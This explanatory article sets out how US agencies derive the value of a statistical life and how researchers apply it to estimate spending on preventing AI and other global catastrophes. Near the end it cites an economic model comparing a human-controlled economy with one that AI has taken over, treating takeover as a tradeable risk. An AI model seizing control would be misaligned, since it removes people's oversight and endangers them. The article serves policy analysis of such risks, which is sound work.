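# The US government's value of a statistical life in cost-benefit estimates of AI catastrophe

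## What the official figures are and how agencies derive them

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the dollar amount US government agencies assign to preventing one expected death when they compare a policy's costs with its benefits. The Department of Transportation currently puts it at $14.2 million. Officials developed the figure for matters such as road safety and air pollution. More recently, the researcher Carl Shulman, the philosopher Elliott Thornley, the economist Charles Jones and others have applied similar figures to disasters that could kill much of humanity, including those caused by artificial intelligence, and argued that governments should spend far more on preventing them.

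Agencies need such a figure because presidents since the early 1980s have required or encouraged cost-benefit analysis, which expresses both costs and benefits in money. To analyze a rule that prevents deaths, an agency therefore needs a dollar value for those deaths. In the 1960s and 1970s, analysts used the victim's expected earnings. In *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life*, the Department of Transportation memo behind today's $14.2 million figure, Trottenberg and Rivkin (2013) recall that many people thought lost earnings understated the loss, since families do not value their members mainly for their pay. Economists turned instead to willingness to pay, the most money a person would give up for a benefit, here a lower risk of death.

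### What the figure prices

Suppose workers require an extra $1,420 a year to accept an additional 1-in-10,000 annual risk of death. Among 10,000 such workers, the added risk causes one more death a year on average, and their extra pay totals $14.2 million, which is the VSL. Dividing each worker's extra pay by the added risk gives the same figure: $1,420 / 0.0001 = $14.2 million.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains the value of a statistical life with an example on its question-and-answer page, *Mortality Risk Valuation*. Each of 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 to cut their own risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Nobody in the group knows whose death that would be, and EPA warns that the figure does not measure what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death. The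 agency has proposed the name "value of mortality risk reduction" because the current one sounds like a price on individual lives.

The arithmetic assumes that payment rises in proportion to the risk removed. Someone who pays $1,000 to remove a risk of 1 in 10,000 should pay $2,000 to remove a risk of 2 in 10,000. Trottenberg and Rivkin limit that assumption to small risks because it fails once the payment takes a substantial part of a person's yearly income. This limit matters when analysts assess catastrophes.

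### Reading the price from wages and from surveys

No shop sells a 1-in-10,000 cut in the risk of death, so economists have to infer its price. Most of the evidence behind the official figures comes from wage-risk studies, which look for the extra pay that workers receive in more dangerous jobs. In its simplest form the researcher fits an equation to data on thousands of workers:

pay = a + b × (job fatality rate) + c × (other traits of the worker and the job)

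The "other traits" are the controls, such as schooling, experience and type of work. The researcher wants to estimate the coefficient b. If the fatality rate is measured in yearly deaths per 10,000 workers and b is $1,420, the VSL is $14.2 million.

The estimate b may include more than the extra pay for danger. A roofer's pay also reflects skill, weather and hard physical work, and any such trait that the controls miss ends up in b. The method also assumes that workers know roughly how dangerous their jobs are. Better data have helped with part of this. Older studies relied on weaker records, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics now counts every fatal injury at work, by industry and by occupation. Some newer studies follow people who change jobs, comparing one person's pay at two levels of risk rather than the pay of two different people.

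Stated-preference studies use surveys instead of labor-market data, asking people what they would pay for a described cut in risk. The researcher specifies which risk respondents should value and can include risks that no job carries. But respondents don't actually pay, and their answers often fail a basic check because they do not reliably offer proportionally more for larger cuts in risk. The implied VSL then depends on the size of the cut in the question. For example, if respondents offer $100 for a cut of 1 in 100,000 and $120 for a cut twice that size, the first answer implies a VSL of $10 million and the second $6 million.

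### The Department of Transportation's figure

In 2008 the department based its guidance on five studies, four of them syntheses of earlier research, and arrived at $5.8 million for 2007. By 2013 it no longer trusted the data behind those syntheses. A panel of five economists unanimously advised it to use only wage-risk studies from the previous ten years that used the Bureau of Labor Statistics' count of deaths and sound statistical methods.

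Trottenberg and Rivkin listed 15 studies that use the count and kept nine. They dropped two because the estimates, $21.7 million and $36.2 million in 2012 dollars, looked implausibly high. They also dropped one that measured risk by occupation only, two that gave no estimate for workers as a whole, and one that covered only people who drive for a living. The other nine estimates range from $7.2 million to $12.8 million and average $9.14 million, which the department rounded to $9.1 million.

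Including the two high estimates would raise the average by some 40%, to about $12.7 million. There were reasons to leave them out (one study's author conceded that its values were very high), but calling them "implausible" is a judgment about what the answer should be. The nine studies are also not independent. They share a source of data on deaths, and the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who sat on the advisory panel, wrote or co-wrote six of them.

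Each year the department moves the figure forward for prices and for real income, meaning income after inflation. Written as a formula, the update is

VSL in new year = VSL in 2012 × (prices in new year / prices in 2012) × (real income in new year / real income in 2012)^e

The department measures prices with the Consumer Price Index and income with the median weekly earnings of wage and salary workers. The exponent e is the income elasticity, the percentage by which the VSL rises when real income rises by 1%. The department sets it at 1.0, up from 0.55, which came from work by Viscusi and Joseph Aldy. Newer estimates ran from about 1.3 to 1.6. Trottenberg and Rivkin chose a value between the old figure and the newer estimates because the research was unsettled, and because the difference in VSL between rich and poor workers at one time may not show how a whole population's VSL changes as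 it grows richer.

With an elasticity of 1.0, the price terms cancel out and the VSL grows as fast as median earnings in current dollars. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), a page the department keeps up to date, lists the VSL by base year, the year whose prices and incomes a figure reflects. The VSL rose from $9.1 million for 2012 to $12.5 million for 2022 and $13.2 million for 2023, which is the source of the "roughly $13 million" that writers often quote. It then rose to $13.7 million for 2024 and $14.2 million for 2025, the figure in effect since March 20, 2026.

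That is a rise of 56% in thirteen years. Consumer prices rose about 40% over the period, which leaves about 11% for growth in real earnings. The choice of elasticity has therefore made little difference so far, much less than the choice of studies in 2013. The old elasticity of 0.55 would give about $13.5 million today, and 1.44, one of the newer estimates, would give about $14.9 million.

Analysts make a separate adjustment for deaths prevented in later years. Under the 2013 guidance, the VSL grows by 1.07% a year, the forecast at the time for real wage growth, with no allowance for future inflation. At that rate, a death prevented ten years after the base year is valued at about $15.8 million before applying a discount rate (the yearly percentage by which future costs and benefits are reduced).

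The department also asks analysts to repeat their calculations with a low value of $5.2 million and a high value of $12.9 million, both in 2012 dollars. Scaled up like the central figure, these values are about $8.1 million and $20.1 million for 2025. The range comes from one of the nine studies and contains the estimates of the other eight. Trottenberg and Rivkin tell analysts not to attach probabilities to it, so presenting it as a 90% or 95% interval adds a probability that the department did not supply.

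### The Environmental Protection Agency's figure

EPA's figure is older and at first looks much lower. The agency recommends $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, updated to the year of the analysis. The appendix *Mortality Risk Valuation Estimates* in the current edition of EPA's guidelines for economic analysis gives the same value as $10.7 million in 2022 dollars.

EPA's central estimate is based on 26 estimates published between 1974 and 1991, 21 from wage-risk studies and five from stated-preference studies. They range from $1.3 million to $30.2 million in 2022 dollars. EPA fitted a Weibull distribution to them, which excludes negative values and can have a long right tail, and took its mean. The standard deviation is $7.2 million, about two-thirds of the mean, so the underlying evidence is very scattered. A simple average of the wage-risk estimates is $11.7 million, compared with $6.2 million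 for the stated-preference estimates.

EPA concedes that the studies are dated, that most may contain considerable measurement error, and that they may reflect "obsolete preferences for risk and income". It has been working on a replacement for more than fifteen years. Newer research is plentiful. A 2025 review by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development covered 277 studies from 49 countries, according to *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, a critique from Resources for the Future, a Washington environmental economics research institute.

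EPA's $10.7 million is in 2022 dollars, while the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million is in 2025 dollars. Prices rose by about 10% between those years, which brings EPA's figure to about $11.8 million. (Fortune (2026) gives EPA's earlier value as approximately $11.7 million.) Income growth accounts for most of the remaining gap. EPA's guidelines allow analysts to raise the value of deaths prevented in future years as incomes grow, using elasticities of 0.08, 0.40 and 1.0, but EPA has adjusted its default figure only for inflation since the first version, $4.8 million in 1990 dollars. Adjusting it for income growth from 2012 onward as well would bring it to about $13.1 million with the Department of Transportation's method, or about $12.3 million with EPA's middle elasticity of 0.40.

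| Figure, in millions of dollars | Base year 2012 | Base year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Transportation, central | 9.1 | 14.2 |
| Transportation, low and high | 5.2 and 12.9 | 8.1 and 20.1 |
| EPA, updated for prices only | 8.4 | 11.8 |
| EPA, with income growth from 2012 (elasticity 1.0) | 8.4 | 13.1 |

In 2012 dollars, the EPA and Department of Transportation figures were only about 8% apart. Some of that closeness is probably luck, because the two agencies averaged quite different sets of estimates. EPA's set includes several estimates above $20 million, the kind of result that the Department of Transportation excluded, but a cluster below $3 million offsets them.

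Both agencies apply one value to everyone, regardless of age or income. They also apply a value based largely on workers' choices about workplace accidents to people and dangers that the studies did not cover. EPA lists eight features of a risk that affect how people perceive it, including whether it is voluntary and whether it is ordinary or catastrophic, but finds too little evidence to adjust the value for most of them.

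### EPA's change of practice in 2026

In January 2026 EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of cutting ozone and fine particles (PM2.5), which meant it no longer applied the VSL to the deaths avoided. Resources for the Future points out that these avoided deaths had accounted for most of the measured benefits of all federal regulation for several decades.

The change came in a rule on emissions from new gas turbines, which the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) dates to January 15. In the economic analysis for that rule, EPA (2026) wrote that it will keep estimating emissions but will not monetize the effects of the two pollutants until it is "confident enough in the modeling". It mainly objects to false precision, because past analyses often multiplied tons of pollution by a national average benefit per ton, although the harm from a ton depends on where it is emitted and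 who lives downwind. The agency also doubts the estimates of harm in places where the air already meets federal standards. Nearly all of the argument concerns how many deaths a ton of pollution causes, rather than how to value those deaths in dollars. "Mortality valuation" appears only once, in a list of examples of uncertainty.

Press coverage often treated the decision not to monetize these health effects as setting the VSL to zero. Fortune wrote that the VSL had disappeared and that a human life now carried a market value of $0 in decisions on these pollutants. The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) noted that no earlier administration had counted it as zero. An agency spokesperson replied, in Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026), that declining to monetize a health effect is different from declining to value it.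 That is a fair description of the guidance, but it fits the accounting in the turbine rule less well. EPA's 2024 proposal for the same turbines included health benefits of up to $670 million, according to E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*. The final rule still counted the industry's costs in dollars but gave no dollar figure for health.

Resources for the Future objects that uncertainty has never been a reason to omit benefit estimates. EPA's own guidelines call for a central estimate with a range, and its analysts had published such ranges for decades. The turbine analysis also discusses the uncertainty in its cost estimates in only a few lines and reports those estimates anyway. This seems the stronger argument. A wide range would have shown readers how uncertain the benefits were and still let them compare benefits with costs.

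EPA has since extended the practice beyond turbines, repealing mercury standards for coal plants without weighing the cost to public health, as Inside Climate News' *Without Weighing Costs to Public Health, EPA Rolls Back Air Pollution Standards* reported. On May 13, EPA head Lee Zeldin told members of Congress that staff were developing a more precise way to price health benefits and that he hoped the agency's science advisers would support the result, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Crafting New Way to Tally Health Benefit Costs, Zeldin Says* (2026).

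Outside economists have meanwhile continued to calculate the dollar value of health benefits. After EPA repealed greenhouse gas standards for power plants in September, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated that the health benefits lost through worse air were worth more than double the savings EPA had claimed.

EPA still recommends a VSL of $7.4 million in 2006 dollars for every analysis that puts a value on lower risks of death. It last updated the question-and-answer page containing this guidance on January 26, 2026, after the turbine rule. The Department of Transportation, which the change does not affect, raised its own figure two months later.

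## Calculating whether a prevention programme passes the test

Shulman gave a short version of the argument in the podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work* (October 2021). If US agencies will spend up to $4 million to save one citizen's life, the deaths of all 330 million Americans would be a loss of about $1.3 quadrillion. The philosopher Toby Ord has put the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster at about one in six over the next century. Removing a hundredth of that risk would then be worth about $2.2 trillion in American lives alone ($1,300 trillion × 1/6 × 1/100). Shulman thought this reduction would cost far less, and that its benefits would likely be more than 1,000 times its cost.

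The $4 million figure was low even then, since the Department of Transportation (DOT) uses $11.8 million for 2021. The cost is the weaker part of the argument, because Shulman assigns a cost to reducing the risk without naming a program that would do it.

### The calculation step by step

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, supply a program. They count only global catastrophes, meaning events that kill at least 5 billion people, and only the benefits to Americans. Their method comes down to one formula:

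benefit = cut in risk × share of people killed × US population × VSL / (1 + discount rate)^years

The calculation starts with Ord's estimates of the risk over the next hundred years, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, so the chance of at least one is about 17%. Spread evenly over the century, that is about 1.85% a decade. A global catastrophe here means one that kills at least 5 billion people, or at least five in every nine, since the world has fewer than 9 billion. An average American alive today therefore has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

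These inputs are uncertain. Ord's 10% for AI is the product of a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance that it then leads to an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. The calculation may overstate deaths because it assumes that every such catastrophe kills at least 5 billion people, whereas some could leave billions alive but permanently powerless. It may also understate near-term risk because it spreads the 10% evenly over the century. Shulman and Thornley expect advanced AI sooner than Ord did, and if the whole 10% fell within the next four decades, the risk from AI alone would be about 2.6% a decade instead of 1.05%. But they also mention that the most dangerous period could be more than a decade away.

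However, the formula includes only the cut in risk, not the size of the risk itself. The 1.85% is mainly useful for checking whether a claimed cut is believable.

The program is a bundle of measures that Shulman and Thornley expect to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. Their itemized total is $319.6 billion:

- $176.4 billion for the pandemic preparedness plans in the Biden administration's 2023 budget, extended from five years to ten
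- $122.4 billion for a national network that would monitor wastewater and waterways for new pathogens
- $0.8 billion for the body that implements the Biological Weapons Convention
- up to $10 billion for reducing the risk of nuclear war
- up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance

They then assume the whole bundle cuts the risk of global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, which is about a twentieth of the total risk for that period. To make this plausible, they ask the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds that match everything known about ours and differ in whatever is uncertain. They claim that the program would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of those worlds. This claim is a judgment and has not been measured. They call it a low bar and say that a full defense would take more space than they have.

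Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points, which saves an expected 181,500 lives in a population of 330 million. At $7 million each, the bottom of DOT's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the whole benefit at the end of the decade. Discounting over ten years at 7% reduces the benefit to $646 billion, or 1.6 times the cost.

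Officials make the same calculation for a level crossing. DOT's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), a set of slides for grant applicants, works through a $50 million project to separate a road from a railway at a crossing where seven people died in ten years. Preventing 0.7 deaths a year at $13.7 million each is worth $9.59 million a year, and shorter waits for drivers add about $400,000. After discounting at 7%, ten years of benefits are worth about $57 million and the project costs $41 million, a ratio of 1.4. DOT tells applicants to document how they expect a project to reduce crashes. The death count for the crossing comes from an accident database, but no such record exists for a global catastrophe.

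### How far the result moves

Shulman and Thornley regard the inputs above as deliberately cautious. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the cut, and they pair it with DOT's central VSL for 2021, $11.8 million, and a discount rate of 3%. The benefit rises to $8.05 trillion and the ratio to just over 20. Most of that increase comes from the larger cut, the least certain input, which multiplies the benefit by five. The higher VSL multiplies it by about 1.7 and the lower discount rate by about 1.5. A cut of 0.5 points would remove more than a quarter of the decade's risk, which is a much stronger claim than saying the program prevents catastrophe in one world in 1,000.

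DOT's VSL has since risen to $14.2 million. Using it in the cautious case gives a benefit of about $1.31 trillion and a ratio of 3.3, but this replaces a low value with a central one. The low end of DOT's range was about $6.7 million for 2021 (rounded to $7 million) and is about $8.1 million today, which gives a ratio of 1.9.

| Case | Cut in risk (points) | VSL | Discount rate | Benefit | Ratio to $400 billion |
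|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Thornley, cautious | 0.1 | $7.0 million | 7% | $646 billion | 1.6 |
| Cautious, low end of DOT's range for 2025 | 0.1 | $8.1 million | 7% | $747 billion | 1.9 |
| Cautious, central VSL for 2025 | 0.1 | $14.2 million | 7% | $1.31 trillion | 3.3 |
| The same at 3% | 0.1 | $14.2 million | 3% | $1.92 trillion | 4.8 |
| Shulman and Thornley, preferred | 0.5 | $11.8 million | 3% | $8.05 trillion | 20.1 |
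| The same at 7% | 0.5 | $11.8 million | 7% | $5.50 trillion | 13.7 |

The updated rows slightly overstate the program's value relative to its cost, because they compare a VSL in 2025 dollars with costs estimated several years earlier. Raising the $400 billion by 10% for inflation would lower the ratio from 3.3 to about 3.0.

Because the risk reduction is so uncertain, it helps to calculate the smallest reduction at which the program would still break even. With a VSL of $7 million and a 7% discount rate, that is 0.062 percentage points. With a VSL of $14.2 million, it is about 0.031 points. If the reduction is 0.1 points, the program breaks even at a VSL of about $4.3 million. The cautious case therefore still passes with a VSL well below DOT's range, but it fails if the true reduction is half of what Shulman and Thornley assume.

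### The AI share

The headline result covers three risks. About 94% of the itemized cost is for biological threats and about 3% is for AI work, so neither the 1.6 nor the 20 is an estimate of the return on AI safety spending.

Ord made a related criticism when he and Thornley discussed a draft. He argued that governments can fund parts of a bundle separately, so each part has to justify its own cost. If the bundle only just passes on average, and some parts are much better than others, the weaker parts probably fail. Thornley agreed that a more detailed analysis would have to address this, but said each part would plausibly pass with less cautious inputs. In response, he wrote a new paragraph with a less conservative ratio.

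A separate argument for the pandemic measures does not depend on an estimate of global catastrophe. COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, by one estimate that Shulman and Thornley cite. Cutting the yearly chance of a pandemic that bad by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures cost. Pandemics of that size have happened about once a century, so the yearly chance is around 1%, and the program would have to cut it by a fifth. There is no comparable historical frequency for AI disasters.

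A break-even point can still be calculated for the AI work alone. At a 7% discount rate, $10 billion spent today has to produce $19.7 billion of benefits in ten years, or about 1,400 expected American lives saved at $14.2 million each. A global catastrophe would kill about 181.5 million Americans, so the work breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.00076 percentage points, or 1 in 131,000. On Ord's figures, that is less than a thousandth of the AI risk in an average decade.

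Anyone who takes the risk seriously will find that threshold easy to accept. This strengthens the argument but also calls for care, because no one could distinguish a cut of 1 in 131,000 from no cut at all, or from a small increase. The calculation shows that $10 billion is cheap if the work helps even slightly, but an analyst has to argue from the details of a given project whether it helps. Passing the test also does not settle how much to spend in total, which Jones's model addresses.

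### Which discount rate applies

The discount rate matters because the benefits come ten years after the costs. Discounting reduces the value of those benefits by 49% at a rate of 7%, 26% at 3% and 18% at 2%.

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the official discount rates in two documents, Circular A-94 for federal spending programs and Circular A-4 for regulations. The Biden administration revised both in 2023. For regulations, it replaced the rates of 7% and 3% with a single rate of 2%, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. Under the Trump administration, OMB restored the 2003 version of Circular A-4 in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. In April, it restored the 1992 version of Circular A-94 through *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025).

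A $400 billion spending program would therefore fall under OMB's *Guidelines and Discount Rates for Benefit-Cost Analysis of Federal Programs* (1992). That circular sets a base discount rate of 7% after inflation, roughly what private investment earned before tax when OMB wrote it. The 7% rate that Shulman and Thornley present as a cautious choice is now the standard one for spending. Analysts should also show how the result changes at other rates, so a 3% version can appear beside the main result but can't replace it. *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192*, from OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations, confirms that Circular A-4 requires both 3% and 7% for regulations.

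Each year OMB also publishes a much lower set of discount rates, based on Treasury borrowing costs, that is easy to use by mistake. The 2026 rate for a ten-year project is 1.6% after inflation. OMB (2026) states that these rates do not apply to regulatory analysis or to benefit-cost analysis of public investment. They are for decisions such as whether to lease or buy a building.

Shulman and Thornley also leave out a supplementary calculation that the 1992 circular requires. Taxes distort the economy, and OMB estimates the loss at 25 cents per dollar raised, so the calculation multiplies public spending by 1.25. This raises the programme's cost from $400 billion to $500 billion and lowers the cautious benefit-cost ratio from 1.6 to 1.3.

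### Whose lives count, and lives or years

Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save at least 5 million expected lives worldwide, less than 4% of them (181,500) American. OMB tells analysts to focus on US citizens and report effects abroad separately, so the main result leaves out nearly everyone the program would save. Shulman and Thornley see a case for including foreigners and cite as precedent the Biden administration's estimate of the harm from carbon dioxide, which counted damage in other countries. That precedent is weaker now that DOT no longer recommends that applicants put any dollar value on cuts in greenhouse gases.

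Shulman and Thornley estimate that about 80% of the American years of life saved would go to people who are already alive. Counting only those years reduces the $646 billion to $517 billion, which still exceeds the cost, but only barely once the cost includes the 25% allowance for taxes.

Health economists often value years of healthy life instead of whole lives. At the time of the catastrophe, Americans would have about 14.6 billion years of life left in total, or around 44 years each. In the cautious case, at $100,000 a year, a 0.1-point cut in risk is worth $412 billion after discounting at 7%, only 3% more than the program costs. At $50,000 a year, a threshold that US researchers often cite for medical treatments, the cut is worth half as much and the program as a whole fails the test. Shulman and Thornley object that the $50,000 figure has no principled basis and that nobody has updated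 it since the mid-1990s. Adjusting it for inflation and economic growth gives more than $100,000. The VSL still gives a higher value. Spread over 44 years, a VSL of $7 million is about $160,000 a year, and one of $14.2 million is about $320,000.

### Smaller countries

Ord also objected that the argument works much less well outside the United States. Britain has about a fifth of the population, so it captures about a fifth of the benefit from a safer world. Its government uses a VSL of around £2 million, which Ord put at roughly a fifth of the US figure. Together, these differences make the same program worth about 1/25 as much to Britain, and the preferred ratio of 20 would fall to about 0.8. To pass the test there, the $10 billion of AI work would need to cut the risk by about 0.019 percentage points, or nearly 2% of the AI risk in an average decade on Ord's figures.

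Thornley replied that countries can share the cost. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion measure that cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious inputs, it is too expensive for the United States alone, but a group of countries that split the bill would each come out ahead. Ord answered that such agreements are notoriously hard to reach even when every party would gain, and that an argument that depends on them is weaker. Thornley pointed to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. According to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, cost-benefit analysis favored American action even if no other country joined, and favored it more strongly if others did. The $10 billion of AI work fits that pattern for the United States because even a small cut in risk would repay it, but no country would have reason to start the $1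 trillion measure alone.

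## Estimating how much to spend on AI risk in total

Shulman and Thornley test whether one set of programs is worth its cost, while Charles Jones asks what share of national income a country should spend on reducing AI risk in total. His paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), begins with a rough calculation. At a VSL of $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US GDP per head (about $85,000). If the danger comes once in the next 10 to 20 years, people could spread that payment over the period at 5% to 10% of income a year. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

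The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk for certain. Spending on AI safety might remove only part of it, or none, so Jones builds a model to find the point beyond which further spending isn't worth its cost.

### The model and its results

In the model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for about ten years. At the end of that period, AI either kills everyone or leaves them to live out their lives. Safety spending lowers the chance that it kills them. At the best split, the last dollar spent on safety does as much good as the last dollar consumed, which gives

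spending / consumption = responsiveness of risk to spending × risk × value of remaining life

Responsiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests 0.01 as a low value, at which 1% more spending would cut a risk of 1% to 0.9999%. He uses 1% for the risk, close to the 1.05% per decade from Ord's estimate. The value of remaining life is the VSL divided by annual consumption per person, or $10 million / $56,000, which is about 180. Multiplying the three gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

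The full model replaces the guess of 0.01 for responsiveness with a curve relating risk to spending. At baseline, half of the 1% risk remains no matter how much is spent, and spending a full year's GDP removes half of the rest, which lowers the total risk to 0.75%. Responsiveness at the best level of spending is then 0.275, which is the main reason that level rises from 1.8% to 15.8% of GDP a year.

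| Case | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (1% risk, VSL of $10 million) | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| VSL of $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| VSL of $15 million | 20.2 | 0.62% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
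| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| Future people count as much as one extra current population | 29.5 | 0.56% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random, including a risk between 0% and 2% and a VSL between $5 million and $15 million. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. When Jones let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. Each run calculates the best amount for someone who knows all the inputs. A government that doesn't know them has to choose a single amount, and the average across runs is not necessarily the best choice.

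These figures come from a March 2025 draft. Jones repeated the simulation results in slides that August, and Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports the same average. The abstract of Jones's published chapter keeps the main conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases considered.

### A problem with the scale

By Jones's rule, the best amount to spend is zero if the product of three numbers is below 1. The numbers are the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate (0.5 at baseline), the number of years in the period (10), and the value of eliminating all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP (0.6). The baseline product is 3. If spending were five times less effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best amount would be zero. The best amount would also be zero if the risk were 0.1% instead of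 1%.

The 10 in this rule looks like a mistake. Eliminating all the removable risk is worth 0.6 of a year's GDP, so eliminating half of it is worth 0.3. But eliminating half costs a full year's GDP, which is more than it is worth whether the country pays in one year or over ten. The model uses ten years of spending to reduce the risk, but it measures the value of life in single years of consumption instead of ten-year periods. This makes life worth ten times too much relative to the spending.

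The mismatch also appears in dollar terms. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person. It cuts the risk by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth about $33,000 a person at a VSL of $10 million. The program would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test because it costs about four times as much as the benefit is worth.

Without the extra factor of ten, and with all other inputs unchanged, the best amount to spend at baseline falls to zero. Spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4%, or about 1.8% with the Department of Transportation's 2023 VSL of $13.2 million. The best amount is 8.3% of GDP a year at a risk of 5%, and 15.8% at a risk of 10%, the same as Jones's original baseline result. The simulations use the same formula, so their averages are probably also too high.

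A large budget is therefore justified only if the risk is several percent, rather than 1%. In a survey that Jones cites, AI researchers' median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, although these estimates were not limited to the next decade.

The rough calculation needs the same correction, because its result of $1,000 a person ($10 million × 1% × 0.01) covers the whole period. That is 1.8% of one year's consumption, or 0.18% a year when spread over ten years.

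### What the money would buy

The rough calculation still favors some spending at a risk of 1%, while the corrected full model favors none. They differ because the rough calculation assumes that responsiveness stays at 0.01 however little a country spends, which makes the first dollars extremely effective and some spending always worthwhile. In the full model, the first billion dollars achieve little more than the hundredth billion.

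Nobody has measured which is closer to the truth. Jones draws the effectiveness of spending a year's GDP from a uniform distribution between 0% and 99% because there is no data to narrow the range. The VSL, whatever its faults, is based on decades of wage-risk studies. In the table above, cutting effectiveness from 50% to 20% lowers the spending estimate slightly more than halving the VSL does.

Shulman and Thornley are far more optimistic than Jones about how much spending reduces risk. They assume that $400 billion would cut the total risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. On Jones's baseline curve, the same amount would cut AI risk by about 0.0045 points. Combining Jones's model with Shulman and Thornley's cost estimates would therefore mix assumptions that differ by a factor of more than 20.

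Actual spending is far below any of these budgets. A pseudonymous forum post, *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten) (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), estimates the worldwide total at just over $100 million in 2024. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) cites an older estimate of about $50 million for 2020. One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion, about 3,000 times the 2024 total. Even the corrected rough calculation, at $100 a person each year, comes to $33 billion for the United States, about 330 times the 2024 total.

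Estimates of safety spending depend on what counts as safety work, especially inside AI companies, but a wide gap would remain even if actual spending were ten times the estimate. The case for spending more than today is therefore much stronger than the case for any particular share of GDP, since it depends only on the next few billion dollars being reasonably effective. The model also places no limit on how quickly a small field can put new money to use, so we can't use it to estimate how fast budgets should grow.

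In his *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, the economist Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York offers two other comparisons: the United States spends roughly 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP on limiting climate change, and investment in AI itself was about 1% of GDP when he wrote. He also questions whether safety spending can be separated from the pace of AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk would affect both. During the pandemic it was fairly clear what people gave up and which deaths they were trying to avoid, but it is less clear what an investment in AI safety would consist of.

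Joshua Gans, an economist who attended the conference where Jones presented the paper, goes further, arguing that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow AI progress dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable. This is somewhat overstated, since AI companies also hope to use each generation of AI to help supervise and train the next, a strategy that Growiec and Prettner describe, though it may not work. But if Gans is even partly right, a safety budget leaves out much of the cost of reducing the risk. Jones's model takes income as given, so it doesn't include the loss from delaying AI's benefits.

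### The price of delay

AI's benefits may include longer lives, and an analyst who values deaths from AI at the VSL has to value deaths that AI prevents the same way. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks how large a one-time risk of AI killing everyone people should accept in exchange for economic growth of 10% a year. The answer depends on the risk-aversion parameter, which describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At a value of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, and people should accept a risk of up to 33%. At 2 or 3, they should accept 2% at most, because extra years of life are worth far more to them than extra goods.

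If AI also halves death rates, however, people should accept a risk of about 25% even when the parameter is 3, because death from cancer and death from AI are equally bad from a selfish point of view, and only the total risk matters. In Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma*, the case for accepting high risks is weaker if the economy can also grow without advanced AI. Jones told Stanford GSB (2024) that none of his results are predictions or prescriptions.

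Growiec and Prettner use a second model to study a similar choice, between an economy that AI has taken over, which grows at 30% a year, and one that stays under human control and grows at 1.75%. With a discount rate of 3% and a risk-aversion parameter of 1.5, a planner acting for humanity would accept the AI takeover only if the chance of immediate extinction were below 0.28%. With a risk-aversion parameter of 1, the limit is about 45%.

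Growiec and Prettner also calculate willingness to pay. With a parameter of 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. They conclude that the world spends far too little on safety. The 87.5% figure assumes that the payment removes the entire risk, so it is the most that complete safety could be worth, not a recommended budget.

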